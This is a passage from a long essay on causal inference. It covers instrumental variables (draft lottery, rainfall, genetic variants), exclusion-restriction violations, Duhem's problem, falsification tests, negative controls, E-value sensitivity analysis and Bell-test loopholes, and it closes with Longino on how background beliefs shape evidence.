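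Other researchers have used the draft as an instrument for education, to ask whether college makes people less likely to smoke. Here college is the treatment and military service is the side route. Deuchert and Huber (2017), in *A Cautionary Tale About Control Variables in IV Estimation*, argue that the lottery probably violates the exclusion restriction in studies of service because it affects deferments. They also warn against the usual repair in studies of education, which is to compare only men with the same veteran status. Veteran status is a collider, since both the lottery number and a man's own traits affect it. A veteran with a high, safe number probably wanted to serve, while one with a low number may have had no choice, so among veterans the number is related to character and no longer random. The 1969 draw was not fully random either, because officials mixed the capsules badly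 and men born late in the year tended to get low numbers. Researchers can safely adjust for birth date, because it is fixed before the draw.

*Schooling and the Vietnam-Era GI Bill* (Angrist and Chen, 2011) used data from the 2000 census and found that veterans had gained a good deal of schooling. It attributes the gains to the GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education, and not to draft avoidance, the side route that critics feared. If this is right, the extra schooling is part of the effect of service, and the exclusion restriction holds. The restriction would fail if the lottery had instead raised schooling through draft avoidance. By 2000 the effect of service on earnings was also close to zero, which fits Angrist's 1990 calculation that the loss would fade by about age 50, although that estimate had a standard error of 16 years.

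Whether a side route matters also depends on the outcome. In *The Effects of Vietnam-Era Military Service on the Long-Term Health of Veterans*, Wang, Flores and Flores-Lagunes (2021) bounded the lottery's effect on the health of men who would not have served whatever number they drew. Any effect on those men must have bypassed service, and they found no evidence of one. However, Washington Monthly reported that the political scientists Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker found that draft numbers changed men's political attitudes, and that military service did not account for the change. The lottery may therefore be a sound instrument for studying veterans' health but a poor one for studying their political attitudes.

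### Rain as an instrument

Social scientists have often treated the weather as a natural lottery because nobody chooses it. In an influential 2004 argument, Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti used rainfall to estimate how far a loss of income provokes civil war. A dry year lowers incomes in countries that depend on farming, and the researchers assumed that rain affects conflict through income.

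Rain also turns roads to mud, which makes it harder for armies and rebels to reach each other. Suppose a dry year cuts income by 5 per cent and raises the risk of conflict by 6 percentage points. The instrumental formula gives 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 points of risk for each per cent of income lost. If 2 of the 6 points come from dry roads, the correct figure is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and the formula overstates the effect of income by half.

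Miguel and his co-authors anticipated the objection. They looked at data on usable roads and found that rainfall shocks made no difference to how much of the network people could use. A development researcher writing on the World Bank's blog called the test suggestive but not definitive. He had worked for years in Zambia, where a heavy rainy season can cut off whole districts for months and bad weather makes it hard to gather a large group anywhere. A national figure for usable roads might miss these effects.

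In a study described by Harvard IQSS, the university's institute for social science, Heather Sarsons tested more directly whether rain affects rioting only through income. She looked at Indian districts downstream from dams, where incomes depend much less on rainfall. If rain affects rioting only through income, it should matter much less in those districts, but it predicted riots just as strongly there as elsewhere. A defender could reply that riots spread downstream from neighbouring districts with bad harvests, but this defends the exclusion restriction by giving up the assumption of no interference between districts.

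If one researcher uses rain as an instrument for income and another uses it as an instrument for voter turnout, each has published evidence of a possible side route in the other's study. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon applied this reasoning in *Rain, rain, go away*, where he reviewed 289 studies that connect weather with something else and counted 194 potential violations of the exclusion restriction. An early version of the paper, discussed in the 2020 post *Piranhas in the rain* on Gelman's blog, gave a count of 137. Similarly, Deuchert and Huber note that economists have used the origin of a country's legal system as an instrument for the quality of its institutions, its inflation rate, the inequality of its land ownership and several other things.

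Each of the 194 weather-linked variables in the catalogue creates a side route only if it also affects the outcome under study, and even then its influence may be too small to matter. Mellon therefore also calculated how large the side effects would have to be to overturn published results. According to PoliSciData's summary, plausible sizes are often large enough. Mellon recommends that researchers list the known effects of weather and work out which could bias their estimate.

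The economist Marc Bellemare (2015) defends a narrower use of such instruments. He argues that an instrument "lives or dies by the controls" around it, so a researcher may be able to close the side routes by adjusting for them. This can work when she knows what the routes are and has measured them. But it runs into the difficulty with veteran status, because most of the variables she would want to adjust for, such as the state of the roads, are consequences of the rain.

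### Genes as instruments

Chance largely determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits, and nothing later in the child's life can change it. Mendelian randomisation uses genetic variants as instruments. If a variant raises body mass, and people who carry it also have more heart disease, researchers infer that body mass contributes to heart disease.

The inference fails if the variant affects the disease in some other way, which geneticists call horizontal pleiotropy. They distinguish it from vertical pleiotropy, where a variant changes one trait and that trait changes another. *HOPS*, a paper that tries to measure horizontal pleiotropy across the genome, uses LDL cholesterol as the standard example of vertical pleiotropy. If cholesterol itself causes heart disease, any variant that raises cholesterol should raise the risk of disease, whatever gene it is in. Schooling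 paid for by the GI Bill would also be a vertical effect.

Having many genetic variants lets researchers check for side routes in a way the draft lottery did not. Each variant gives its own estimate of the causal effect, which is its effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the supposed cause. If no variant has a side route to the outcome, these estimates should agree apart from chance. *Detection of widespread horizontal pleiotropy in causal relationships inferred from Mendelian randomization* (Verbanck, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test for variants whose estimates are out of line with the rest and applied it to 4,250 pairings of 82 traits and diseases. Of the 191 pairings where the usual method found a clear causal effect, 93 (49 per cent) showed signs of these side routes, known as horizontal pleiotropy.

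Many of these side effects were small. One variant, in a region known to influence Alzheimer's disease and cholesterol, raised the estimated effect of body mass on C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, from 0.35 to 0.39. Others mattered more. At the ordinary threshold for statistical significance, removing the outlying variants significantly changed 22 of 229 estimates, in both directions and by amounts that averaged as much as twice the size of the corrected figure. Another 24 effects stopped being significant, though Verbanck and colleagues note that a few may have done so only because fewer variants give less precise results.

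Rahu, Tambets and colleagues (2025), in *Mendelian randomization with proxy exposures*, traced two such errors to their biological source. In one, eight variants that alter proteins also change the level of pyruvate in the blood, and together they suggested that pyruvate affects the number of red blood cells. No known mechanism connects the two directly. But red blood cells get all their energy by breaking down sugar, a process that ends in pyruvate, and four of the eight variants alter enzymes that carry it out. These variants deprive the cells of energy and also lower pyruvate, so the lack of energy, rather than the pyruvate level, affects the number of cells. The other four variants, which lie outside that pathway, gave an effect of about zero.

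One of those other four is in the gene GCKR. *Genome-wide association study for circulating metabolic traits in 619,372 individuals* links it to 231 of the 249 traits it covers, which makes it a very fat-handed intervention.

In the second case, an enzyme called HAL turns histidine into a natural sunscreen in the skin, which reduces the body's production of vitamin D. A common variant increases HAL in the skin but barely changes the amount of histidine in the blood. If we used the fall in blood histidine to measure the enzyme's activity, we would divide the variant's effect on vitamin D, −0.0414, by 0.014 and get −2.96. The estimate from two rare variants that alter the enzyme itself is −0.152, about a twentieth as large. The first estimate is so far off because the common variant is a very weak instrument for blood histidine, while its real effect takes place in the skin.

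Defenders of the method can cite cases where it worked. People who inherit low LDL cholesterol have less heart disease, and trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs later confirmed the connection. C-reactive protein is strongly correlated with heart disease, but the genetic studies did not support a causal role. Hemani, Bowden and Davey Smith (2018), in *Evaluating the potential role of pleiotropy in Mendelian randomization studies*, concede that the absence of horizontal pleiotropy is an "unprovable assumption" and argue that researchers can make their conclusions more reliable by combining methods that fail in different ways. This is sensible, but it is hard to say how reliable the combination is. *MR-link-2*, the paper that introduced one of the newer methods, notes that scientists have few pairs of such traits for which they know whether a causal link exists, and so few cases to test the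 methods on.

Rahu and colleagues propose still relying on the random inheritance of genetic variants, but to answer a different question. They restrict the instruments to variants in one gene and treat pyruvate or histidine only as a measure of the activity of that gene's protein. This requires two new auxiliary assumptions. Each variant must act through the gene in question and not a neighbour, and the measure must respond closely and directly to the protein. They chose their two examples largely because they could tell where to look from the enzymes' names, pyruvate kinase and histidine ammonia lyase, and they warn against automating the procedure.

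### Changing one state of mind

Psychologists want to know whether negative thoughts cause anxiety or merely accompany it. Experimenters can't alter a thought directly. They have to talk to people, give them exercises or show them something, and each of these may also affect people's mood, sleep or hopes of getting better. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that interventions on the mind are therefore likely to be fat-handed. They are also likely to be "soft", meaning that they influence the target while its usual causes continue to act on it, which violates Woodward's first condition.

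Suppose a course of therapy lowers a score for negative thoughts by 2 points and a score for anxiety by 6. If the therapy works only through the thoughts, each point of negative thinking adds 3 points of anxiety. If 4 of the 6 points come from the patient's relief at being taken seriously, each point adds only 1. Ignoring side effects that also help the patient therefore exaggerates the importance of the thoughts. Nobody has a general estimate of the size of this error. The experimenter has only questionnaires to measure what the therapy changed, and a questionnaire about thoughts may also partly measure mood.

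Eronen adds that researchers can realistically hold other causes fixed only by averaging over groups, and a finding about a group may not apply to a particular member.

The philosopher Michael Rescorla takes a more favourable view. *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation* (Rescorla, 2018) defends the view that psychology explains behaviour by specifying how it would have differed had an intervention altered someone's mental states. Its examples come largely from research on perception, which suits this approach because an experimenter can change one feature of an image and leave the rest alone, and because well-developed theories predict which mental estimate the change should shift. But this is an account of what psychological explanations mean, so someone could accept it and still agree with Eronen that experimenters seldom manage the intervention it describes.

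*Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) proposes disturbing the variables in turn, recording which others change, and then looking for a set of causes whose relation to the outcome stays the same under every disturbance. The paper applies this method to data on attitudes to eating meat. In its standard form, invariant prediction works even if an intervention changes several of the recorded causes at once, but not if it affects the outcome directly, so it still requires a weaker form of the exclusion restriction. If the researchers have recorded all the beliefs that matter, this is a real improvement for studies of attitudes, where a message about animal welfare may well change several beliefs together.

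As with the clinic's letter, a clinician can learn whether the whole therapy package works without knowing which state of mind it changed. But the clinician can't conclude from this that a shorter course targeting only negative thoughts would work as well.

### How the side effects came to light

Angrist's records show that eligible men earned about 2.5 per cent less than ineligible men. If the lottery had no side effects, this gap would mean that service reduced veterans' earnings by 15 per cent. But the gap would be the same if service reduced earnings by 18 per cent and the lottery also led some men to get more schooling, or if service reduced them by 12 per cent and the lottery also led to some extra delinquency. We could not tell these three explanations apart by collecting more records. Kuziemko could look for dodging down because she knew how draft boards classified men, and Sarsons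 could test the rainfall argument because she knew what a dam does for a farmer.

The genetic studies come closest to an exception. The eight pyruvate variants gave conflicting results, which prompted Rahu and colleagues to look further but did not show which variants to distrust or why. Consistent results would not have settled the matter either. The four variants in the sugar pathway gave quite similar results because they all had the same side effect, yet pyruvate was not the cause.

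## Can auxiliary assumptions be tested or removed?

With the pyruvate variants, Rahu and colleagues faced a problem that the French physicist Pierre Duhem had described in 1906. A hypothesis usually implies a prediction only together with auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false.

Suppose a doctor thinks the active ingredient in a pill cures an illness. She gives the pills to the winners of a large lottery and predicts that they will recover more often than the losers, but they don't. Either the ingredient doesn't work, or she was wrong to assume that the winners took their pills.

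### Where to put the blame

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling argued that scientists can still assign blame sensibly if they consider how confident they were in each premise beforehand. Suppose the doctor gave her hypothesis a probability of 0.6 and the auxiliary assumption 0.9, and thought the two were independent. The prediction could not fail if both were true, and she gave failure a probability of 0.5 otherwise.

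| Case | Probability before | Probability of this case and a failure | Probability after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the hypothesis true | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Only the auxiliary true | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The failure had a total probability of 0.23, and dividing each figure in the third column by 0.23 gives the last column. The probability of the hypothesis falls from 0.6 to about 0.13, while that of the auxiliary falls only from 0.9 to about 0.78, so the failure counts mostly against the hypothesis, which she trusted less.

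The answer depends on the 0.5 as well as on her starting probabilities. Suppose that swallowing any pill usually helps patients with this illness, so a failure has probability 0.1 if they took the pills and the ingredient is useless, and 0.9 if they didn't take them. The probability of the hypothesis then falls only to 0.43, while that of the auxiliary falls to 0.29.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, objects that this kind of reconstruction doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't show which premise scientists should reject. She argues that they often find out by testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately. The doctor could test the winners' blood for the drug. If the tests made her 99 per cent sure that the winners had taken their pills, her original figures would give the hypothesis a probability of about 0.015. If the tests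 showed that they hadn't, the failure would not be evidence either way about the ingredient, and her probability for the hypothesis would return to 0.6.

A Bayesian can also include the blood test in the calculation, so Mayo's objection is strongest against anyone who uses the starting probabilities instead of a test. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) takes a similar view in defending Karl Popper's falsificationism. Auxiliary hypotheses can gain support by surviving tests, and scientists can use that support to decide what to give up.

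Changing an auxiliary assumption to save a theory can lead to discoveries, though it can look like cheating. Gershman (2019) makes this argument using the discovery of Neptune. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws, gave up the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. Astronomers later tried to explain Mercury's orbit in the same way by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit. In both cases, astronomers could test the new assumption by pointing a telescope at the place where the planet should be.

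### Inequalities for instruments

The lottery theorem assumes that the draw is random, that it affects recovery only through the treatment, and that there are no defiers. According to *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026), Alexander Balke and Pearl first noticed in 1997 that these assumptions together have consequences that data can contradict. The earlier clinic lottery shows how the test works, with figures given as shares of all winners and of all losers.

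| | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
| Treated and recovered | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Treated and still ill | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Untreated and recovered | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Untreated and still ill | 0.20 | 0.55 |

If there are no defiers, a loser who took the treatment and recovered must be an always-taker. The draw should have put the same share of such people among the winners, where they would also take the treatment and recover. The winners' figure in the first row therefore can't be smaller than the losers', and the same is true of the second row. In the last two rows, the losers' figure can't be smaller than the winners', because an untreated winner must be a never-taker, who would also have gone untreated if she had lost. The clinic's data pass all four tests.

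But they would also pass if the letter had a large side effect. Suppose the letter raises the never-takers' recovery rate from 0.5 to 0.8. The winners' figure in the third row becomes 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, still below 0.35, but the estimated effect on compliers rises from 0.2 to 0.44. The test detects the side effect only if the letter raises the never-takers' recovery rate by more than 0.375.

The guide therefore warns that passing the test is no evidence that an instrument is valid, even in a large sample. Toru Kitagawa, who developed a formal version of the test in 2015, proved that data satisfying the inequalities are always compatible with some valid instrument, so a more sophisticated test of the same data would not help.

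The test for side effects also assumes that there are no defiers. *Testing Exclusion and Shape Restrictions in Potential Outcomes Models* (2025) gives the weaker inequality that remains without this assumption. No patient would both recover and stay ill if untreated, so the share of losers who go untreated and stay ill, plus the share of winners who go untreated and recover, can't exceed 1. For the clinic, the sum is 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.75. Even if the letter cured every never-taker, the sum would only reach 0.95, so without the assumption about defiers, the test could not detect any effect of the letter on the never-takers.

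If the data fail the stronger test, the researcher faces Duhem's problem again, since the exclusion restriction or the assumption about defiers may be false. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2026) shows how she can sometimes narrow it down when the treatment has several levels, by testing the assumption about how people respond to the instrument, first alone and then together with the exclusion restriction. If the data contradict the assumption on its own, it is false. If they contradict it only in combination with the exclusion restriction, at least one of the two is false. For a treatment that varies continuously, such as a dose, *Non-testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables* (2018) reports that testing the instrument's validity requires a further restriction, for example that responses change smoothly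 or always in the same direction.

A simpler check can reject a valid instrument. *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025), a guide for agricultural economists, describes a test that Di Falco and colleagues used in 2011. They checked whether the instrument predicted the outcome among untreated cases, reasoning that a valid instrument shouldn't. But the clinic's lottery is valid by construction, and untreated winners recover at a rate of 0.50 against 0.39 for untreated losers. The rates differ because only the untreated losers include compliers, who do worse without treatment than the other untreated patients. *A Practical Introduction to Regression-based Causal Inference in Meteorology (II)* (2025) warns against this kind of comparison because the treatment is a collider, influenced by both the lottery and the patients' own traits.

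The agricultural guide also recommends the sounder check of looking at people for whom the instrument and the outcome should be unrelated. If the clinic sent its letters to patients at a branch where nobody could get the treatment, any gain among the winners there would have to come from the letter. Sarsons used the same idea when she looked at rainfall downstream of dams. The check assumes that any side effect would also appear in the group being checked. If the letter works by giving patients hope of treatment, it may do nothing at a branch that doesn't offer the treatment.

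### Negative controls

Researchers without an instrument can apply the same logic using a negative control, a pair of variables that, as far as anyone knows, are not causally related. If the usual analysis finds an "effect" between them, something other than causation is producing it. *Machine learning for improving high‐dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies* recommends negative controls for detecting bias that remains after adjustment. It also discusses positive controls, which are effects known to exist, but some researchers doubt their value because the size of such effects is seldom known.

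Flu vaccination in older people is a well-known example. Many observational studies had found that vaccinated people were much less likely to die in winter. In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues studied about 72,000 Americans aged 65 and over and also compared deaths among the vaccinated and unvaccinated before the flu season began, when the vaccine could have had little effect.

| Period | Risk of death, vaccinated relative to unvaccinated |
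|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 |
| During the flu season | 0.56 |
| After the flu season | 0.74 |

The vaccinated group had the greatest advantage when no flu was circulating. This is probably because people close to death tend not to get vaccinated, so the vaccinated group was healthier from the start.

The lower death rate among vaccinated people before flu season is strong evidence of bias, but it doesn't reveal the vaccine's true effect. To correct the estimate, a researcher has to assume something about how the bias changes over time. If the bias during the season were the same as before it, the corrected ratio would be 0.56 ÷ 0.39 = 1.44, and the vaccine would appear to increase deaths. If it were the same as after the season, the ratio would be 0.56 ÷ 0.74 = 0.76, a sizeable benefit. Even detecting the bias depends on the belief, based on knowledge of flu, that the vaccine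 doesn't prevent deaths before the flu arrives. And finding no difference in a control comparison is reassuring only if the hidden causes that might distort the main comparison would also distort the control.

Researchers can also check an observational study against a randomised trial of the same treatment. Karlsson (2026), in *Safer causal inference*, explains that the gap between treated and untreated people with the same recorded characteristics should be the same in both studies if no hidden factor distorts the observational study and the treatment works equally well for such people in both populations. A mismatch shows that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which. Karlsson also develops tests for data from several hospitals that drop the assumption of equal effects. They assume instead that differences between hospitals in how doctors choose treatments are unrelated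 to differences in how patients fare. This would be a poor assumption if hospitals with sicker patients also trained their doctors differently.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Some assumptions cannot be tested with the data. A researcher can still ask how badly such an assumption would have to fail before her conclusion changed. This is called sensitivity analysis, and its best-known early use was in the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer.

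By the 1950s researchers had found a strong correlation between smoking and lung cancer, but nobody could ethically assign people to smoke. Fisher suggested that a gene might incline people to smoke and also give them cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers and smoking does not affect cancer risk, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

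To see why, let a share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of non-smokers carry the gene. Let the risk of cancer be a with the gene and b without it, where a is larger. The ratio of the two groups' risks is

[p₁a + (1 − p₁)b] / [p₀a + (1 − p₀)b].

This ratio is largest when b is zero, meaning that only carriers get cancer, and it then equals p₁/p₀. A gene that 10 per cent of non-smokers carry would therefore have to occur in at least 90 per cent of smokers. One that 12 per cent of non-smokers carry couldn't explain the correlation, because it would have to occur in 108 per cent of smokers. Most experts thought such a strong link between a gene and smoking was implausible, and Karlsson counts this argument among the reasons people accepted that smoking causes cancer.

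VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned this idea into a number that any study can report. They describe a hidden cause by two risk ratios. One, R₁, is the most by which the hidden cause can multiply the risk of the outcome. The other, R₂, is the most by which any level of it is more common in one treatment group than in the other. Together they can change the observed risk ratio by a factor of at most

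B = R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1).

The E-value is the strength at which R₁ and R₂, if equal, could just explain away the whole result. Setting both to E and B to the observed ratio RR gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. So a hidden cause could explain the result if it multiplied the risk of the outcome by at least 3.41 and was at least 3.41 times as common in one group as in the other.

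VanderWeele and Ding apply this to a study in which babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk. The study adjusted for income and education but not for the mother's smoking. If smoking multiplied the risk of death by 4 and was twice as common among mothers using formula, B would be 1.6, and the ratio could fall to 3.9 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 2.4. The E-value is 7.2, or 3.0 for the lower end of the confidence interval. Breastfeeding was also associated with less childhood leukaemia (a ratio of 0.80), but the E-value is only 1.8, or 1.4 for the end of the interval nearest to no effect. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the leukaemia result (p < 0.001), but a fairly weak hidden cause could have produced it.

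The clinic's original records give a risk ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 and an E-value of about 2.4. In the version where the treatment does nothing, severity explains the whole difference in recovery. Mild cases are three times as common among the treated as among the untreated, and 2.7 times as likely to recover as severe ones, so both ratios exceed the E-value. But the E-value alone does not show whether such a factor exists.

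*The impossible confounder*, a paper about COVID-19 vaccines, uses a looser form of Cornfield's inequality, which requires only that the product of the two risk ratios be at least as large as the observed risk ratio. Under this form, a factor three times as common among the vaccinated could explain a tenfold difference in risk if it changed the risk of disease by a factor of 3.4. Under VanderWeele and Ding's formula, no effect on disease risk would be large enough, because B is always smaller than either ratio when both exceed 1. The looser form is therefore safe to use when defending the vaccine's effect, since it overstates how much a confounder could explain.

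### Critics of the E-value

The E-value requires no assumption about how many hidden causes there are or how common they are, which its critics consider the problem. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, note that it is only a transformation of the risk ratio and contains no information about the subject being studied. John Ioannidis and colleagues worried that dozens of weak hidden causes could together explain away a result with a high E-value. Greenland worried instead that a low E-value makes a study look worse than it is, because adjusting for age and sex also removes much of the influence of unrecorded factors related to them.

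Sjölander and Greenland use Swedish records to show that the two worries are compatible. Among 288,253 cancer patients, those who had used anti-inflammatory painkillers were more likely to be diagnosed later with depression, anxiety or stress. Adjusting for the 14 other characteristics in the records gave a ratio of 1.15, which they treated as the true value for the exercise. They then pretended that some or all of those characteristics were unrecorded.

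Without adjustment the ratio was 1.24, only 7 per cent too high, and the E-value was 1.79. By VanderWeele and Ding's definitions, the two risk ratios for the 14 characteristics together were 9.93 and 261, far above the E-value. Confounding that strong could in principle have produced the 1.24 from a true ratio of 0.13. The two figures are so large because they are maxima over every combination of characteristics, including very rare ones. A reader who compared them with the E-value would have dismissed an estimate that was nearly right. Likewise, an E-value as high as 7 doesn't by itself make a study safe.

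The simulation generously assumes that only the 14 characteristics matter, but it shows that the E-value is hard to interpret when the hidden cause is a combination of many things. The E-value is easier to interpret when the researcher has one specific factor in mind, such as smoking, and some idea of how strong it is.

Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) found that, in practice, few papers reporting E-values concluded that hidden causes threatened their results. The other papers had E-values about as large as the E-values in those few. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, whose lead author was VanderWeele, responds by asking researchers to name the hidden causes they have in mind and to compare the E-value with the strength of characteristics they did measure. That makes the E-value much more useful, but it also brings back the judgement about the subject that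 the formula left out. VanderWeele and Ding themselves say that an E-value depends on what the study has already adjusted for and does not cover bad measurement, missing data or biased selection of participants.

### Hidden versions of the treatment

Most sensitivity analyses address hidden differences between people. Knaeble and colleagues address hidden differences between versions of the treatment, which can distort a result even if the people are comparable. They illustrate their two-stage method with examples that include a survey of 6,605 people about marijuana and hard drug use. Of those who had used marijuana, 34 per cent had also used hard drugs, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

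The first stage deals with differences that exist from the start, in this example from conception. Identical twins share their genes, but if one twin uses marijuana or hard drugs, the other often doesn't, so chance events after conception must matter a good deal. Knaeble and colleagues use the twins' rates of agreement to limit how much genes and early circumstances could explain. They conclude that the difference due to later events is between 0.15 and 0.52.

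But those later events include more than marijuana. A teenager who starts using it may also start drinking, or may have been through a run of misfortunes. The second stage represents these other events with K, the average gap between the difference that arises naturally and the difference that intervening on marijuana alone would produce. The effect of marijuana then lies between 0.15 − K and 0.52 − K. If K is 0.15, the range is 0 to 0.37, so marijuana may have no effect. Knaeble and colleagues think it plausible that K is at least that large.

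Nothing in the survey determines K, so the result depends on how well the researcher knows what else accompanies the treatment. The design of a study can help. In a randomised trial of a COVID-19 vaccine, 8 of 21,728 vaccinated people fell ill, against 162 of 21,720 who received a placebo. Neither the participants nor the staff knew who had received the vaccine, so Knaeble and colleagues think it reasonable to set K at about zero. In an unblinded trial, people who knew they were vaccinated might have taken fewer precautions.

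The method also assumes that people in the study are independent of one another, which is doubtful for drug use because people often get drugs from friends. The twin figures come from other studies, so a researcher must also assume that chance plays as large a part among the survey's participants as it did among those twins.

### Removing assumptions in physics

Physicists have gone furthest in replacing auxiliary assumptions with better experiments. In a Bell test, a source sends two particles to two detectors set apart from each other. At each detector an experimenter chooses one of two settings, such as the angle of a filter, and gets a result of +1 or −1. The two detectors' results are correlated. The natural explanation is a common cause, for example that the particles left the source with matching instructions. In 1964 John Bell proved that any explanation of this kind limits how strong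 the correlations can be. John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt turned his proof into a practical test in 1969.

Let A₀ and A₁ be the results the first particle would give under its two settings, and B₀ and B₁ the results for the second. These are potential outcomes, and as with the clinic's patients, nobody can see both A₀ and A₁ for the same particle. For every pair,

A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁ = A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁).

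B₀ and B₁ are either equal or opposite, so one of the brackets is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The total is 2 or −2 for every pair, so its average, S, is at most 2. The limit also holds if the particles have only probabilities of giving each result, as long as those probabilities don't depend on what happens at the other end, so dropping conditional excluded middle doesn't avoid the limit. Quantum theory predicts values of S up to 2√2, or about 2.83.

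A measured value above 2 refutes the common-cause explanation only if three other premises hold, and each has a counterpart at the clinic.

| Premise in a Bell test | Counterpart at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Fair sampling: the detected pairs are like the pairs that escape detection | Dropout doesn't bias the comparison |
| No signalling: no ordinary signal passes between the detectors during a measurement | One patient's treatment doesn't affect another |
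| Independence: the settings are unrelated to the particles | Treated and untreated patients are comparable |

If fair sampling fails, ordinary particles can give any value of S up to 4. Suppose each pair is prepared at random for one of the first detector's two settings, and the first particle escapes detection whenever the detector is on the other setting. Pairs prepared for setting 0 carry instructions that make A₀B₀ and A₀B₁ both equal to 1. Pairs prepared for setting 1 make A₁B₀ equal to 1 and A₁B₁ equal to −1. Among the detected pairs, S = 1 + 1 + 1 − (−1) = 4. Half of the first particles would go undetected, which would have looked normal in the early experiments because their detectors missed most of the particles.

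Physicists first closed the two gaps in separate experiments. In 1998 Gregor Weihs and colleagues placed detectors 400 metres apart and chose the settings so late that no signal, even at the speed of light, could carry the choice to the other side in time. They measured S at 2.73, but they detected only about 5 per cent of the photons. In 2001 Mary Rowe and colleagues used charged atoms, which they could detect nearly every time, and measured S at 2.25. But the atoms were only a few thousandths of a millimetre apart, so a signal could have passed between them.

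In 2015 three teams each closed both gaps in a single experiment. At Delft, Bas Hensen and colleagues used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. A signal from a third station showed when the electrons were ready, and the team counted every trial after such a signal, so no results were missing. In 245 trials they measured S as 2.42, with a standard error of 0.20. Teams in Vienna and in Boulder, Colorado, used photons, very efficient detectors and a version of the inequality that counts a missed photon as a result, so they did not need to assume fair sampling.

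| Team | Particles | Distance between detectors | Largest probability of such a result under the common-cause explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delft | electrons | 1.3 km | 0.039 |
| Vienna | photons | 58 m | 4 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Boulder | photons | 185 m | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The Delft figure would be weak evidence by itself, but the other two leave almost no room for chance.

The physicists could remove the no-signalling premise because they had a law that no signal, known or unknown, can travel faster than light, although that law was itself under test. Researchers who study draft lotteries or therapy have no such law to limit the routes by which an intervention might act, so they have to think of the routes one at a time.

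Even so, the experiments don't settle what to believe instead. Some physicists accept influences that travel faster than light, and others give up the idea that every correlation has an ordinary cause. In 2015 Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens showed that any ordinary causal diagram that reproduces the results must violate faithfulness. For instance, if one end of the experiment affects the other, the effect must cancel out so exactly that nobody could use it to send a message.

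The premise that the settings are independent of the particles remains. The inequality combines results from four groups of pairs, one for each combination of settings, and treats the groups as comparable. If something in the past influenced both the particles and the devices that chose the settings, the groups might differ, and S could exceed 2 even if the other premises were true. In the 2015 experiments, fast random number generators chose the settings, but something in the past could still have influenced both the generators and the particles.

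Physicists have shown that any common influence on the settings and the particles would have had to act further and further in the past. In 2018 Dominik Rauch and colleagues used light from distant quasars to choose the settings and still found a violation of Bell's inequality. A common influence could explain that result only if it acted at least 7.8 billion years ago. No experiment can rule out an influence from the beginning of the universe, and a few physicists, including Gerard 't Hooft, take that possibility seriously. Shimony, Horne and Clauser argued in 1976 that this kind of scepticism would dismiss the results of practically all experiments. It would also allow that some event long ago arranged the clinic's lottery to pick the patients who were going to recover anyway.

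## Does every inference depend on premises particular to its context?

The physicists who ran the Bell tests still had to assume that nothing in the distant past had matched the detector settings to the particles. Some philosophers think no experiment could remove every such premise. In their view, data are evidence for or against a hypothesis only in light of other beliefs, and those beliefs differ from one subject to the next.

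### Red spots and grey hats

*Evidence and Hypothesis* (Longino, 1979) starts with a mother who sees red spots on her daughter's stomach and concludes that the girl has measles. She does so because she believes red spots are a symptom of measles. If she thought they were a symptom of a stomach disorder, she would take them as evidence of that instead. Someone who associated spots with good fortune might take them as a sign of health.

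Two people can also draw the same conclusion from different beliefs. Two men enter a house, see a grey hat on the banister and conclude that Jones is at home. The first believes that only Jones owns a hat of that shade, and the second knows that Jones always throws his hat there. If the second man believed that only Smith threw his hat there, he would conclude that Smith was in. Longino points out that judging the colour to be better evidence than the position depends on a further belief, such as that the shade is harder to copy.

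She argues that science works in the same way. In the 1770s the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated a compound of mercury and collected a gas in which things burned unusually brightly. Because he believed that burning objects release a substance called phlogiston into the air, he took the bright flames as a sign that the gas was air without its phlogiston, which could absorb more of it. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier believed that metals combine with part of the air when heated. He took the release of the gas and its unusual properties as evidence of a separate component of air, which he later named oxygen. The two men agreed about what had happened in the experiment, since Lavoisier began from Priestley's own description of it.

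Longino also denies that we can recognise evidence by its logical form alone. The philosopher Carl Hempel proposed such a rule, under which a white elephant confirms that all grass is green, because it is neither grass nor green. His rule also requires the evidence and the hypothesis to share terms. But physicists support claims about electrons with tracks in cloud chambers, and only a further belief connects the tracks with electrons.

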